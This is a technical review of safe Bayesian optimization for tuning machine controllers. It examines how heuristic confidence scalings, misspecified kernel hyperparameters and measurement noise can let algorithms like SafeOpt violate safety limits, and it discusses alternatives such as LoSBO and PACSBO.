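| Rover moving continuously | 425 | 49.8% | 6.8% |
| Arm among objects | 55 | 50.9% | 3.6% or 0% |

Accounting for random outcomes made a large difference. Shinde and colleagues attribute most of the remaining failures in the second simulation to poorly chosen GP hyperparameters. For the arm, raising the variance that the algorithm assumed from 0.000175 to 0.0002 eliminated the last two violations, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 82 to 76 per cent.

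In the continuous test, the simulated rover's random error had a variance of 0.1 and the algorithm assumed 0.1025, so its estimate of how far the rover might skid was almost exact. A real rover would lack that advantage. The result shows that accounting for randomness helps when its size is known, but an engineer who underestimated the skidding on unfamiliar ground would lose some of that protection.

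The hardware test used a robot arm with a spatula and two arrangements of crisp cans, weighted differently with rocks and foam. In both, the arm reached the far side of the table without tilting a can beyond the limit. Shinde and colleagues report no repeated runs, and even if both arrangements were equally risky, two runs without a violation would be compatible with a violation probability of up to 78 per cent. The comparison was also much easier than the one with GoOSE in simulation, because the other method moved straight to the goal and ignored the cans, which it knocked over. The experiment therefore shows that the new method can work on a real arm, but not that its treatment of random outcomes kept the cans upright.

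## Confidence bounds set by rule of thumb

A safe exploration algorithm can violate a safety limit even on a machine that never changes, if its confidence bounds are too narrow. The width of these bounds depends on the confidence scaling β. SafeOpt's theorem gives a formula for β, but engineers have generally used a small round number instead. The formula's value is much larger, and computing it requires an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the safety function, which engineers don't have.

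### The constants in use

Fiedler and colleagues list the values of β used in several well-known implementations. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2016) used 2 on their quadrotor. Helwa and colleagues (2019) used 3, as did Baumann and colleagues (2021) in GoSafe, a relative of SafeOpt that can switch to a backup controller. Sukhija and colleagues (2023) used 4 in GoSafeOpt, an extension of GoSafe. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation that used a theoretical β. They infer that even the original SafeOpt paper of 2015, which doesn't report its exact settings, relied on some heuristic.

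The practice continued after this warning, which first appeared in a preprint in March 2024. Wang and colleagues fixed β at 2 in their 2025 motor study. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) repeated the warning for control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. They suggested that the habit arose because the bound in the original SafeOpt paper has very large constants and a tighter one from 2017 can be difficult to evaluate.

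If the GP is right, the true value at any one setting has a 2.3 per cent chance of lying below the lower bound when β is 2, 0.13 per cent when β is 3 and 0.003 per cent when β is 4. These percentages apply to a single setting, not to a whole run.

### Deriving the computable bound

Fiedler and colleagues' computable β combines two results from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis of 2012. The derivation starts from the GP's prediction at a setting a, which is a weighted sum of the readings, μ(a) = Σwᵢyᵢ. Each reading yᵢ is the true value g(aᵢ) plus noise εᵢ. The gap between the truth and the prediction is therefore

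g(a) − μ(a) = [g(a) − Σwᵢg(aᵢ)] − Σwᵢεᵢ

The term in brackets is the smoothing error, which would remain even if the sensors were perfect. In an RKHS, the value of a function at a is its inner product with the copy of the kernel centred at a. The smoothing error is thus the inner product of g with a difference: the kernel copy at a minus the weighted copies at the tested settings. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it to the norm of g times the norm of that difference. For the weights that the GP uses, the norm of the difference is never more than σ(a). If B is an upper bound on the norm of g, then

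|smoothing error| ≤ B·σ(a)

The remaining term, Σwᵢεᵢ, is the noise error. Another use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|noise error| ≤ N·σ(a)/√λ, where N² = εᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹ε

Here ε is the vector of all the noise values so far, and K and λ are the GP's kernel matrix and assumed noise variance. N does not depend on a, so a single limit on N covers every setting at once. The thesis provides one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds after every trial:

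N² ≤ 2R²·ln(√det(I + K/λ)/δ)

R is the noise scale, which for Gaussian noise is its standard deviation. Adding the two error bounds and dividing by σ(a) gives

β = B + (R/√λ)·√(2 ln(√det(I + K/λ)/δ))

The first term pays for the size and roughness of the function, and the second for noise.

### The value for a norm of 10

Take a norm bound of B = 10, a failure probability of δ = 0.01, a noise scale of R = 0.1 and a matching noise variance of λ = 0.01. The factor R/√λ is then 1. Before any data, the determinant is 1, and the noise term is √(2 ln 100) = 3.03, so β is about 13.0. After one observation with unit prior variance, the determinant is 1 + 1/0.01 = 101. The noise term rises to √(2 ln(√101/0.01)) = 3.72, and β to about 13.7. (Leaving out the square root of the determinant, an easy slip in copying the formula, would give 14.3.)

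Later values depend on which settings are tried. Repeating one setting adds little to the determinant, but each trial far enough from the others to be uncorrelated with them under the kernel multiplies it by 101.

| Observations | Noise term | β |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 13.0 |
| 1 | 3.72 | 13.7 |
| 20, all at one setting | 4.10 | 14.1 |
| 20, all far apart | 10.08 | 20.1 |

A run of 20 trials must end between the last two rows of the table, where the bounds are seven to ten times as wide as with β = 2.

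The formula can also be solved for the largest norm that a given constant covers. With the same noise values and δ = 0.01, β = 4 covers a norm of at most 0.28 after one observation. A function with that norm could never exceed 0.28 prior standard deviations, so it would be almost flat. Setting β = 2 covers no function, not even one that is zero everywhere, because the noise term alone exceeds 2 after the first observation, even with an accepted failure probability of almost 1.

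β = 2 may still be safe, because the formula gives a value that is large enough, and a smaller one may be enough for a particular function. With exact readings, β would equal B, and β = 2 would be valid for any function with a norm of up to 2. Fiedler and colleagues write that the computable bounds are rarely much larger than common heuristics, but that can be true only for functions with small norms, since β is never less than B.

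### What happened with β = 2 in simulation

To test the rule of thumb, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions with an RKHS norm of 10, using a Gaussian kernel. For each function, they created 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy readings and fitted a GP with the correct kernel and lengthscale. They checked whether the whole function lay within two standard deviations of the prediction. On average, part of the function fell outside this range for 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 across the functions.

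That standard deviation is close to the largest possible. Counts between 0 and 10,000 that average 2,727 can have a standard deviation of at most about 4,450, which they reach only if the bounds fail on every data set for some functions and on none for the others. Whether β = 2 worked therefore depended much more on the function than on the noise. If the same is true of machines, repeated runs on one machine are weak evidence of whether β = 2 will work on another.

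The published descriptions differ on where the bounds failed. The main text of the journal version places the functions on the interval from 0 to 1. The preprint reports the same counts, but its functions extend from −2 to 2, and all the readings come from between 0 and 1. If the preprint is right, three quarters of the interval had no data, and many failures could have been far from any reading. Noise would have had little effect on those failures, which would explain why the results were so close to all or nothing. But SafeOpt would rarely certify settings that far from the data as safe, so these failures would matter less for safety than failures near the data.

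In a second experiment, on a single function, SafeOpt was unsafe in 2,862 of 10,000 runs with β = 2, in 1,338 with the norm understated at 2.5, and in none with the correct norm. Even the understated norm kept β at 2.5 or higher throughout the run, above the usual 2, so violations were less frequent but still occurred.

These counts match the worst results in a larger comparison covering 100 functions, with 10,000 runs of each method on each function. Fiedler and colleagues summarize it as follows:

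| Method | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
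| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

LoSBO is the researchers' own alternative to SafeOpt. Final performance is how far the best setting found scores above the safety threshold, as a share of the largest possible margin.

The rate of more than a quarter for β = 2 applies to the least favourable function, and the average across functions was about one run in 25. The theorem's limit of 1 per cent (δ = 0.01) applies to each function separately, so an average below 1 per cent does not show that the limit was met. With the norm understated at 2.5, the average was 0.859 per cent, but the rate for the worst function was far above 1 per cent.

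The table also shows why engineers prefer a small constant. With a correct norm bound, 30 per cent of runs never started exploring. Mistakenly doubling the bound is safe, but it raised this to 68 per cent. The correct β was also more cautious than necessary. It was meant to allow violations in up to 1 per cent of runs, but none occurred in a million runs.

### What carries over to a machine

The simulations show that a constant β can cause violations by itself. The kernel, lengthscale, noise level and slope bound were all adequate, and the function did not change. Violations occurred with β = 2 and disappeared on the same function when β came from the formula. Hardware tests have not separated this cause from the others. Wang and colleagues' motor test combined β = 2 with hand-chosen kernel variances and unknown measurement noise, so its 139 breaches cannot be attributed to β alone.

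The simulated rates do not predict rates on hardware, because the researchers chose the functions. With unit prior variance, a single kernel-shaped bump with a norm of 10 is 10 units high, while the confidence bounds of a GP with β = 2 and no data are only −2 and 2. A function with the same norm but ten widely separated bumps of equal height would still reach about 3.2, so β = 2 can be expected to fail on some functions of this size. The safety threshold was also demanding, at only 0.2 standard deviations below the function's average value. If the values were normally distributed, about 42 per cent of settings would be unsafe.

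Nobody knows whether the safety function of a typical drone or motor has a norm of 1, 10 or 100 relative to the kernel chosen for it. The norm depends partly on κ, the kernel's setting for the typical size of the function values. If an engineer sets κ to 5 instead of 1, the norm of the same function falls from 10 to 2. Before any data are collected, β = 2 then gives bounds as wide as β = 10 did with κ = 1. Because a large κ can compensate for a small β, readers can't tell how cautious an algorithm was if a paper reports β without κ.

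Many hardware runs with a constant β have reportedly succeeded. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge this, citing the quadrotor, GoSafe and GoSafeOpt, and call the constant a potentially useful heuristic. These reports are compatible with the simulations. At the simulated average violation rate of 3.95 per cent, ten runs on ten different functions would have a 67 per cent chance of no violations.

Fiedler and colleagues argue that tuning β by trial and error could cause the safety violations that SafeOpt is supposed to prevent. They call SafeOpt with a β chosen from experience "a form of cautious BO" (Bayesian optimization), which seems a fair description of most of the hardware tests. Calculating β from the formula would restore the guarantee, but only with a valid norm bound. The proposed solutions therefore either remove the norm from the safety rule or estimate it.

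### LoSBO: a slope bound in place of the norm

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, uses the GP to decide which safe setting to try next but not to decide what is safe. The user supplies a limit E on the size of the noise and a limit L on the slope of the safety function. After a reading y at setting a, the algorithm certifies every setting a′ for which

y − E − L·|a′ − a| ≥ h

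where h is the safety limit. The proof takes one line. The true value at a is at least y − E, and the function can fall by at most L·|a′ − a| on the way to a′, so the true value at a′ is at least h. If E and L are correct and the initial settings are safe, no trial can be unsafe. There is no failure probability, and β affects only how the algorithm explores.

In the drone example, the first flight, at a gain of 1.0, gave a margin of 1.5. With L = 10 per unit of gain and E = 0.3 (three noise standard deviations), LoSBO certifies every gain up to 1.12, so the drone can move to 1.1. The reading of 1.4 there raises the limit to 1.21, so the drone can then move to 1.2. SafeOpt with the computable β and a norm bound of only 2 would not have certified 1.1 after the first flight.

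Safety now depends entirely on the numbers the user supplies. If the slope between 1.0 and 1.1 were actually 20, the margin at 1.1 could be as low as −0.5, and LoSBO would still certify that setting. Gaussian noise is also unbounded, so even with E at three standard deviations, about one reading in 740 is too favourable by more than E. LoSBO's certified set never shrinks, so a setting certified by such a reading stays certified even if later readings contradict it.

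Fiedler and colleagues recommend considering a value of E twice the true noise limit. Every newly certified setting then has a margin at least as large as the worst possible noise, so its reading can't fall below the safety limit and cause a false alarm. They used this value in their own experiments.

LoSBO's lack of safety violations in the simulations is little evidence that engineers can supply the slope bound and noise limit it needs. The researchers calculated the slope bound from the true function on a fine grid and added 10 per cent, and they chose the noise limit themselves. Given correct inputs, the proof guarantees that there will be no violations. The more informative result is that LoSBO also explored better than SafeOpt with the correct norm, and almost every run got started. The proof that SafeOpt will eventually find the best safely reachable setting does not apply to LoSBO,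 although the researchers saw no run in which LoSBO got badly stuck.

For a real machine, Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving the slope bound from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation. They rule out estimating it from trials on the machine, because those trials would already have to be safe. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* that the slope and noise limits are also unknown, and that estimating a slope bound is about as hard as estimating a norm.

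Their example shows how steep a safety function can be. Suppose a controller multiplies the machine's deviation from its target by a constant factor at each time step. Over 100,000 steps, a factor of 0.9999 shrinks a deviation of 1 to less than 0.0001, while a factor of 1.0001 increases it to about 22,000. If the safety function measures the final deviation, a slope bound large enough to cover this jump would stop LoSBO from making useful progress. An engineer could reduce the slope by ending each trial early or capping the measured deviation, so the choice of safety function can matter as much as knowledge of the machine.

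The 2025 abstract lists an automotive tracking controller as ongoing work. Its LoSBO results come from simulations with artificial functions, so they include no hardware violation rate to compare with the rates for a constant β.

### Estimating the norm from data

*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) kept SafeOpt's structure but replaced the guessed norm bound with an estimate updated after each trial. The norm of the GP's mean prediction is easy to calculate, but it tends to approach the true norm from below as data accumulate, so using it directly would make the confidence bounds too narrow. PACSBO instead uses a small neural network to predict the true norm from this value and a measure of how densely the trials cover the space.

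The algorithm then checks the network's prediction against random functions that fit the readings so far. It adds a margin to their average norm because it has drawn only a limited number of them. If the prediction is lower than this total, the algorithm draws more functions, which reduces the margin. If the prediction is still too low after a set maximum number of draws, the algorithm multiplies it by a safety factor chosen by the user. In a toy example with a true norm of 1, the minimum acceptable prediction fell from 5.71 with five readings to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50, so the estimate can become less cautious as readings accumulate.

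The guarantee for the estimate assumes that the average norm of the random functions is at least as large as the norm of the true function. Tokmak and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail, especially if the true norm is very large, there are few readings and the user has set too low a limit on the random functions' coefficients. The user's guess at this limit therefore still affects safety. In one simulation, they deliberately gave both methods overly optimistic assumptions about a function with a norm of 2. SafeOpt, with a norm bound of 0.4, tried unsafe settings, while PACSBO corrected its estimate from the data and stayed safe.

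The 2024 theorem covers the norm estimate but not the safety of a whole run, for which Tokmak and colleagues added a proof in 2025. Their newer algorithm draws 1,000 random functions, sorts them by norm and uses a value near the top of the list, so that a few extreme functions don't determine the estimate. In their experiments, they allowed a 10 per cent chance that the estimate was too low and a further 1 per cent chance that the confidence bounds failed for other reasons. The newer theorem then guarantees a run without violations with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891, and this guarantee itself holds with only 99 per cent confidence. This permits a failure rate of about 11 per cent per run, compared with 1 per cent for SafeOpt with δ = 0.01 and a known norm.

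The new proof also relies on the strong assumption that the norm of the true function behaves like another random draw from the same source as the norms of the 1,000 artificial functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that a real machine has one fixed function and that nobody can sample from whatever process produced it. In their numerical test, the estimate was too low for only two of 200 test functions, but they had built those functions from randomly placed kernel copies, much like the artificial ones, which made the assumption more likely to hold.

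A safe algorithm needs some assumption about how sharply the function can change, because it has no data from the unsafe region. After a single drone flight at a gain of 1.0, a function that stays level up to 1.1 and one that drops sharply before 1.1 fit the data equally well, although the second has a much larger norm. Tokmak and colleagues partly avoid the problem by estimating separate norms for small regions around the tested settings, since they expect the roughest behaviour in unsafe areas that the algorithm will not visit. This helps when the rough area is far away, but at the edge of the safe set the algorithm still has to determine whether settings just beyond its data are safe, and a sharp drop there would do the most harm.

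Tokmak and colleagues tested both algorithms on hardware by tuning two gains of the controller that balances a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to keep a pendulum at its end upright. They reported no failures in 15 trials with PACSBO and none in 30 iterations with the other algorithm in their 2025 paper. They did not describe repeating either hardware run, and two runs are far too few to support a low failure probability. Baumann and colleagues had already used this pendulum set-up for GoSafe with β fixed at 3, and Fiedler and colleagues cite that work among the successes. The pendulum results therefore don't show that estimating the norm prevented a violation.

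## Kernel hyperparameters chosen by hand or fitted to data

The confidence scaling β multiplies the GP's standard deviation σ(a), so even a large β gives little protection if σ(a) is far too small. At untested settings, σ(a) depends on the kernel hyperparameters, which an engineer has to choose before the first trial or fit to the readings as they come in.

### How each hyperparameter changes the bounds

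After a single trial with reading y, the GP formulas become short enough to follow by hand. Let ρ be the kernel's correlation between the tested setting and an untested one. Then

μ = κ²ρy / (κ² + s²)

σ² = κ²·(1 − ρ²κ²/(κ² + s²))

The lengthscale appears only in ρ. With a long lengthscale, ρ stays close to 1 over a large distance, so the term in brackets stays close to zero. The GP then treats the reading almost as if it came from the untested setting. The signal variance κ² sets the uncertainty far from any data, and the noise variance s² limits how much one reading can reduce it.

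In the drone example, the first flight at a gain of 1.0 gave a margin of 1.5. The table shows the GP's prediction for the untested gain of 1.2, with s = 0.1 and β = 2.

| Lengthscale | κ | Mean at 1.2 | Std. deviation | Lower bound | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.62 | −0.08 | No |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.13 | 0.32 | 0.49 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.39 | 0.74 | −0.10 | No |

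In the first row, ρ is 0.785. The mean is 0.785 × 1.5/1.01 = 1.17, the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.785²/1.01) = 0.62, and the lower bound is just below zero. Doubling the lengthscale raises ρ to 0.929 and the lower bound to 0.62 without any new flights. If the true margin at 1.2 is −0.05, the interval for the shorter lengthscale contains that value, and the algorithm does not send the drone there. With the longer lengthscale, the algorithm may send it there and break the limit unless β is above 3.6.

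Halving κ has a similar effect to doubling the lengthscale, and doubling κ can cancel the effect of a lengthscale that is too long, at least at this gain. The noise level s matters less here, since cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the first lower bound only from −0.08 to −0.06. It matters much more at the tested gain, where understating it makes the GP fit one lucky reading too closely.

### Three lengthscales on one function

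In their accelerator paper, Kirschner and colleagues use an artificial objective and constraint to show the danger of choosing too long a lengthscale. They model the same functions with lengthscales of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and compare the settings each GP predicts to be safe. With 0.1, the predicted safe set grows in small steps. With 0.5, the GP predicts the safe region wrongly after only one evaluation, and the algorithm then chooses an unsafe setting.

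A rough calculation, using the kernel and β of 1 from their accelerator tests but ignoring noise and the safety margin, shows how the risk grows with the lengthscale. If the first reading is at half the limit, the GP certifies settings as safe up to 0.04 of the allowed range away with a lengthscale of 0.1, 0.08 with 0.2 and 0.19 with 0.5. After one reading, the certified distance is proportional to the lengthscale, so overestimating the lengthscale by a factor of two doubles the distance the algorithm may jump.

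On the accelerators, operators checked plots of the safe region predicted after the first safe evaluation. If the region seemed too wide, an expert could shorten the lengthscale or narrow the input range. Operators find this easier to judge than an RKHS norm because they know roughly how far they can change a magnet's setting before beam losses rise. The check helps only if they already have some idea of where the limit lies.

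According to Kirschner and colleagues, a GP curve that looks too smooth for the readings later in the run is another sign that the hyperparameters should be set more cautiously.

Their choice of signal variance could also make the GP overconfident. They scale allowed values to run from −1 to 0, so a prior standard deviation of 1 gives an unexplored setting an initial upper bound of +1, which counts as unsafe. But the scaling is based only on the allowed range. A loss signal that jumped to four times its limit would have a scaled value of 3, or three prior standard deviations.

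### Why safe readings say little about the lengthscale

The usual alternative to choosing by hand is maximum likelihood, which picks the hyperparameters that make the observed readings most probable. For N readings in a vector y, the quantity to maximize is

−½ ln det(K + s²I) − ½ yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y − (N/2) ln 2π

The first term penalizes kernels flexible enough to fit almost anything, and the second rewards a good fit. In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) describe how fitting hyperparameters this way can fail with few readings. Short and long lengthscales may then explain the data about equally well, so the likelihood has no sharp peak, and the true lengthscale may be much shorter than the fitted one.

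The drone's first two flights, which gave readings of 1.5 at a gain of 1.0 and 1.4 at 1.1, are an extreme case. With κ = 1 and s = 0.1, the likelihood keeps rising as the lengthscale grows, so if the engineer caps the lengthscale at 1.6, the fit returns 1.6. With β = 2, the GP then certifies gains up to about 1.75, while a lengthscale of 0.4 would not yet allow 1.3. Yet the evidence against 0.4 is very weak, since its likelihood is 43 per cent of the limit approached as the lengthscale grows.

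If the drone now flies at 1.2 and the reading is −0.05, the likelihood of a lengthscale of 0.4 becomes roughly 100 billion times that of 1.6. This one reading is enough to distinguish the two lengthscales, but it comes from a safety violation. Safe exploration keeps the early data inside a small, well-behaved region, where the function may be nearly flat. Fitting the kernel to those data can give a long lengthscale, which widens the certified set until the algorithm reaches a part of the function that behaves differently.

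Waiting for more data before fitting doesn't remove the problem if all the readings come from the same flat region. An engineer could keep the uncertainty from falling too low by capping the lengthscale at a low value, but the cap is another hyperparameter chosen by hand.

### Refitting during a run

SafeOpt's theorem assumes a single kernel that is fixed before the run. Refitting the kernel after each trial violates this assumption, because the kernel then depends on the same noisy readings that the confidence bounds are supposed to cover.

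Refitting can also invalidate the norm bound. A drone function that drops from 1 to −1 between gains 1.0 and 1.1 has a norm of at least 5.3 when the lengthscale is 0.4, and at least 19 when it is 1.6. If refitting raises the lengthscale from 0.4 to 1.6, a bound of B = 10 that was valid at the start could become far too small, although the drone has not changed.

Fiedler and colleagues note that ordinary Bayesian optimization often adjusts hyperparameters during the search, but that theoretical guarantees for this are only slowly emerging. They found that existing results on misspecified kernels did not help, because some give the wrong kind of guarantee and some of the algorithms may try unsafe settings. One such algorithm, which Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause published in 2019, gradually shortens the lengthscale so that the search eventually finds the optimum. Capone and colleagues point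 out that this does not help when safety depends on the uncertainty estimates being right at every step.

Refitting is less risky for LoSBO, which doesn't use the GP to certify settings. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) tested MCLoSBO, a version for several constraints, with and without refitting. Each simulated experiment consisted of 100 runs from the same starting controller, and no run contained a violation. Refitting made the final results more variable. It also made them worse on average when the algorithm waited for each trial to finish before choosing the next.

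SafeOpt-MC, the baseline in that study, also had no violations. But the study compared fitted and fixed hyperparameters only for MCLoSBO, so the SafeOpt-MC result is not evidence that refitting is safe when certification depends on the GP.

### What hardware studies say about their settings

The clearest report of safety violations caused by misspecified GP hyperparameters is second-hand. In their review, Stenger and colleagues attribute it to Wischnewski and colleagues (2019). They write that many researchers have consequently kept their hyperparameters fixed, and that a Matérn kernel with short lengthscales is the most common choice. They add that it isn't always clear how to find suitable values when the function is truly unknown.

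Fixing the values prevents the circular fitting problem, but a wrong value is then never corrected during the run. Stenger and colleagues list Wischnewski's own study among those with fixed hyperparameters and among those with β = 2, so too small a β may have contributed to its violations.

It is also unclear whether an overlong lengthscale triggered the accelerator interlock, which stopped the beam. Kirschner and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed during each experiment and say that a lengthscale of 0.2 worked well in all of them. But they also advise using shorter lengthscales, as they did at low current, which implies that the full-current run used a longer one, and they don't report the lengthscale for that run.

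Other hardware papers give the settings without explaining how they relate to the machine. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* used a lengthscale of 0.1 and a norm of 1 in all its experiments, on both artificial functions and a Franka robot arm. The same two numbers are unlikely to describe both equally well. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (Zagorowska, König and colleagues, 2023) treats the GP's mean and covariance functions as known. Its abstract reports 30 per cent better tracking on a precision-motion system and a sevenfold reduction in computation compared with exhaustive search, but no violation count.

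A controlled test would run the same algorithm on the same machine with several lengthscales and count the violations. On hardware, some of those runs would use configurations that the engineer expects to be unsafe, so researchers do this test in simulation. Tokmak and colleagues gave their norm-estimating algorithm a different kernel from the one that generated the test function, and it still explored safely. They claim no guarantee for this case. The algorithm may tolerate some mismatch because it estimates the norm relative to the kernel it uses, and a poorly matched kernel can lead to a larger estimate and wider bounds.

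Longer lengthscales can save trials, but they can also make a real machine more likely to cross its limits, so a comparison of speed alone can favour riskier hyperparameters. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a study of antenna tuning, repeated its comparison with a lengthscale of 4 instead of 1 and judged each method by the best setting it had found at each of 60 iterations.

### Learning the hyperparameters from related machines

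An engineer with records from similar machines can choose hyperparameters before the new machine runs. *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that takes data sets from several related tasks, such as earlier tuning sessions with the same robot under different conditions, and searches for hyperparameters that would have given reliable uncertainty estimates in all of them.

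The method replays each old session. It gives the GP the first reading and checks its confidence intervals against all later readings, then repeats this with the first two readings, the first three and so on. At each of 20 confidence levels between 80 and 100 per cent, at least that percentage of the later readings must fall inside the interval. With ten readings left, for example, a 95 per cent interval must contain all ten, because nine would be only 90 per cent.

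A pair of lengthscale and signal variance qualifies only if it passes at every level, for every task and at every stage of every session. Very wide intervals would always pass, so the method then chooses the qualifying pair with the smallest average standard deviation.

Checking each pair of lengthscale and variance requires many GP calculations, so Rothfuss and colleagues reduce the number of pairs to test. If a pair fails, they also rule out pairs with a longer lengthscale and a smaller variance, which would be even more overconfident. If a pair passes, they rule out more cautious pairs, whose confidence intervals would be unnecessarily wide. By their formula, locating the best pair to within a sixteenth of the search range takes at most 81 checks, compared with 289 for a grid. They assume that a longer lengthscale never improves reliability, an empirical rule that they say holds in almost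 all cases if the signal variance is large enough.

In a second step, neural networks learn a more detailed prior mean and kernel from the same data. Where data are scarce, the training pulls them towards the simple GP from the first step. The researchers warn that if the simple GP is overconfident, safe exploration with the learned prior will most likely be unsafe too. They tested the method on standard functions and a high-precision motion system. They report that it found good settings with fewer trials while maintaining safety.

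Replaying old sessions in order is a better test than checking randomly chosen readings. A safe algorithm tends to move outwards, so the later readings can be used to check how well the GP predicted readings at settings beyond its earlier data. However, if the old sessions were themselves safe, they contain no readings from beyond the safety limit, so a sharp drop there would not affect the chosen lengthscale.

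The new task must also resemble the old ones. Rothfuss and colleagues assume that the old functions are representative of the new one, for example because all are independent draws from the same random process. Records from ten intact drones may support a long lengthscale that is unsafe for a drone with a cracked propeller. Conditions in the old sessions must vary at least as much as those the new machine might meet, and we can't tell from the data whether they do.

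### Bounds for a range of lengthscales

Capone and colleagues keep a range of plausible lengthscales instead of choosing one. They start from a prior distribution over lengthscales, update it with the readings and find an interval that contains, say, 95 per cent of the updated distribution. They then calculate σ(a) from the shortest lengthscale in the interval, which makes the uncertainty grow fastest away from the data.

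For a single tuned setting, the theorem requires a scaling of

γ·(β + 2‖y‖/s), with γ = √(longest lengthscale / shortest lengthscale)

Here β is the largest scaling needed for any one lengthscale in the interval, and ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of squared readings. The second term accounts for how the GP's mean changes with the lengthscale. For the drone after two flights, with β = 2 and an interval from 0.3 to 1.6, the formula gives about 100 standard deviations, which makes the bounds too wide to certify any new gain.

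Capone and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical value is very high. In their experiments they set the scaling factor to 2 and kept only the switch to the shortest lengthscale, so the tests concern a rule of thumb and not the theorem. They counted how often readings at randomly chosen test points fell outside the bounds:

| Data set | Training readings | One fitted lengthscale | Average over many lengthscales | Shortest plausible lengthscale |
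|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices | 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Mauna Loa carbon dioxide | 50 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Wine quality | 200 | 4% | 4% | 1% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Sarcos robot arm | 10,000 | 97% | Not tested | 1% |

The new bounds were at least as reliable as the others on every data set. A correct GP would leave about 5 per cent of readings outside two standard deviations. (The paper's formula takes the square root of the scaling factor, so a value of 2 may mean 1.4 standard deviations, which would leave 16 per cent outside.) On the house prices, far more readings than that fell outside even the new bounds, which did worse with more data.

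The robot-arm results show that overconfidence can occur with large data sets too. After 10,000 training readings, 97 per cent of the test readings still fell outside the bounds obtained with maximum likelihood, perhaps because the GP had 21 inputs and its kernel fitted the arm poorly.

Capone and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated one-link robot arm, using ten readings as training data, but they report no hardware test. In 100 simulations, controller gains based on their bounds kept the tracking error within the target, while gains based on the other two kinds of GP did not.

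Their guarantee assumes that the unknown function is drawn at random from a GP with the right family of kernel, and that the kernel's lengthscale is drawn from the chosen prior. The stated probability is therefore an average over possible functions, while SafeOpt's δ applies to one fixed function when only the noise varies. The researchers saw no evident way to use data to narrow the range of hyperparameters in SafeOpt's setting.

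When there are few readings, the choice of prior can decide whether the algorithm certifies a setting. Suppose the engineer considers every lengthscale from 0.1 to 1.6 equally likely. After the drone's two flights, the shortest interval containing 95 per cent of the probability starts at about 0.3, and with β = 2 the algorithm rejects a gain of 1.3. If the engineer instead extends the range to 10, most of the probability lies on long lengthscales. The interval then starts at about 1.0, and the algorithm certifies 1.3 from the same two readings.

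## Noisy safety measurements and verdicts that come after the trial

A machine can cross a safety limit even if the kernel is right and β is large enough. SafeOpt's theorem covers only the average safety value of a setting, and individual trials can differ enough from that average to cross the limit. Many algorithms also calculate the safety value only after a trial ends, so they detect a wrong prediction only after the machine has crossed the limit.

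### A safe average and an unsafe trial

If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s and a setting's average safety value lies a distance m inside the limit, the chance that one trial gives a value outside it is

P(outside) = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The table gives the results for the drone, with s = 0.1. The theorem counts a gain in any row as safe, even in the first, where about 31 per cent of flights give a value outside the limit.

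| Average margin in noise standard deviations | Margin for the drone | Trials outside the limit | Chance of at least one in 30 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 31% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 16% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.13% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.003% | 0.1% |

To keep the chance of at least one such trial in 30 below 1 per cent, every gain would need an average margin of at least 3.4 noise standard deviations, or 0.34 for the drone.

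Collecting more data can make this problem worse. The term βσ(a) covers uncertainty about the average and shrinks as readings accumulate, but the noise stays the same. Suppose the GP predicts a margin of 0.05 at some gain with an uncertainty of 0.05. With β = 2, the lower bound is −0.05 and the algorithm does not test that gain. Further flights at nearby gains reduce the uncertainty to 0.02, which raises the lower bound to 0.01. The algorithm may now choose the gain, and nearly a third of its flights there will give a value outside the limit. If the best performance is close to the limit, the algorithm will keep returning to gains like this one late in the run, when its model is most accurate.

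### Sensor error and real variation

Those flights endanger the drone only if the noise is real variation, such as gusts, rather than sensor error. The GP models both with a single noise variance.

If the two kinds of noise are independent, their variances add up. The drone's total standard deviation of 0.1 could consist of a sensor error of 0.06 and a real variation of 0.08, because 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.1². At an average margin of 0.05, the drone would then actually exceed its speed limit on 27 per cent of flights. If the two numbers were swapped, it would exceed the limit on 20 per cent of flights, and if all the noise were sensor error, it would never exceed it. The readings would have the same distribution in each case, so the engineer cannot tell from the safety data alone which one applies. A second, independent speed sensor would help, because variation that both sensors record on the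 same flight is real, while disagreement between them is sensor error.

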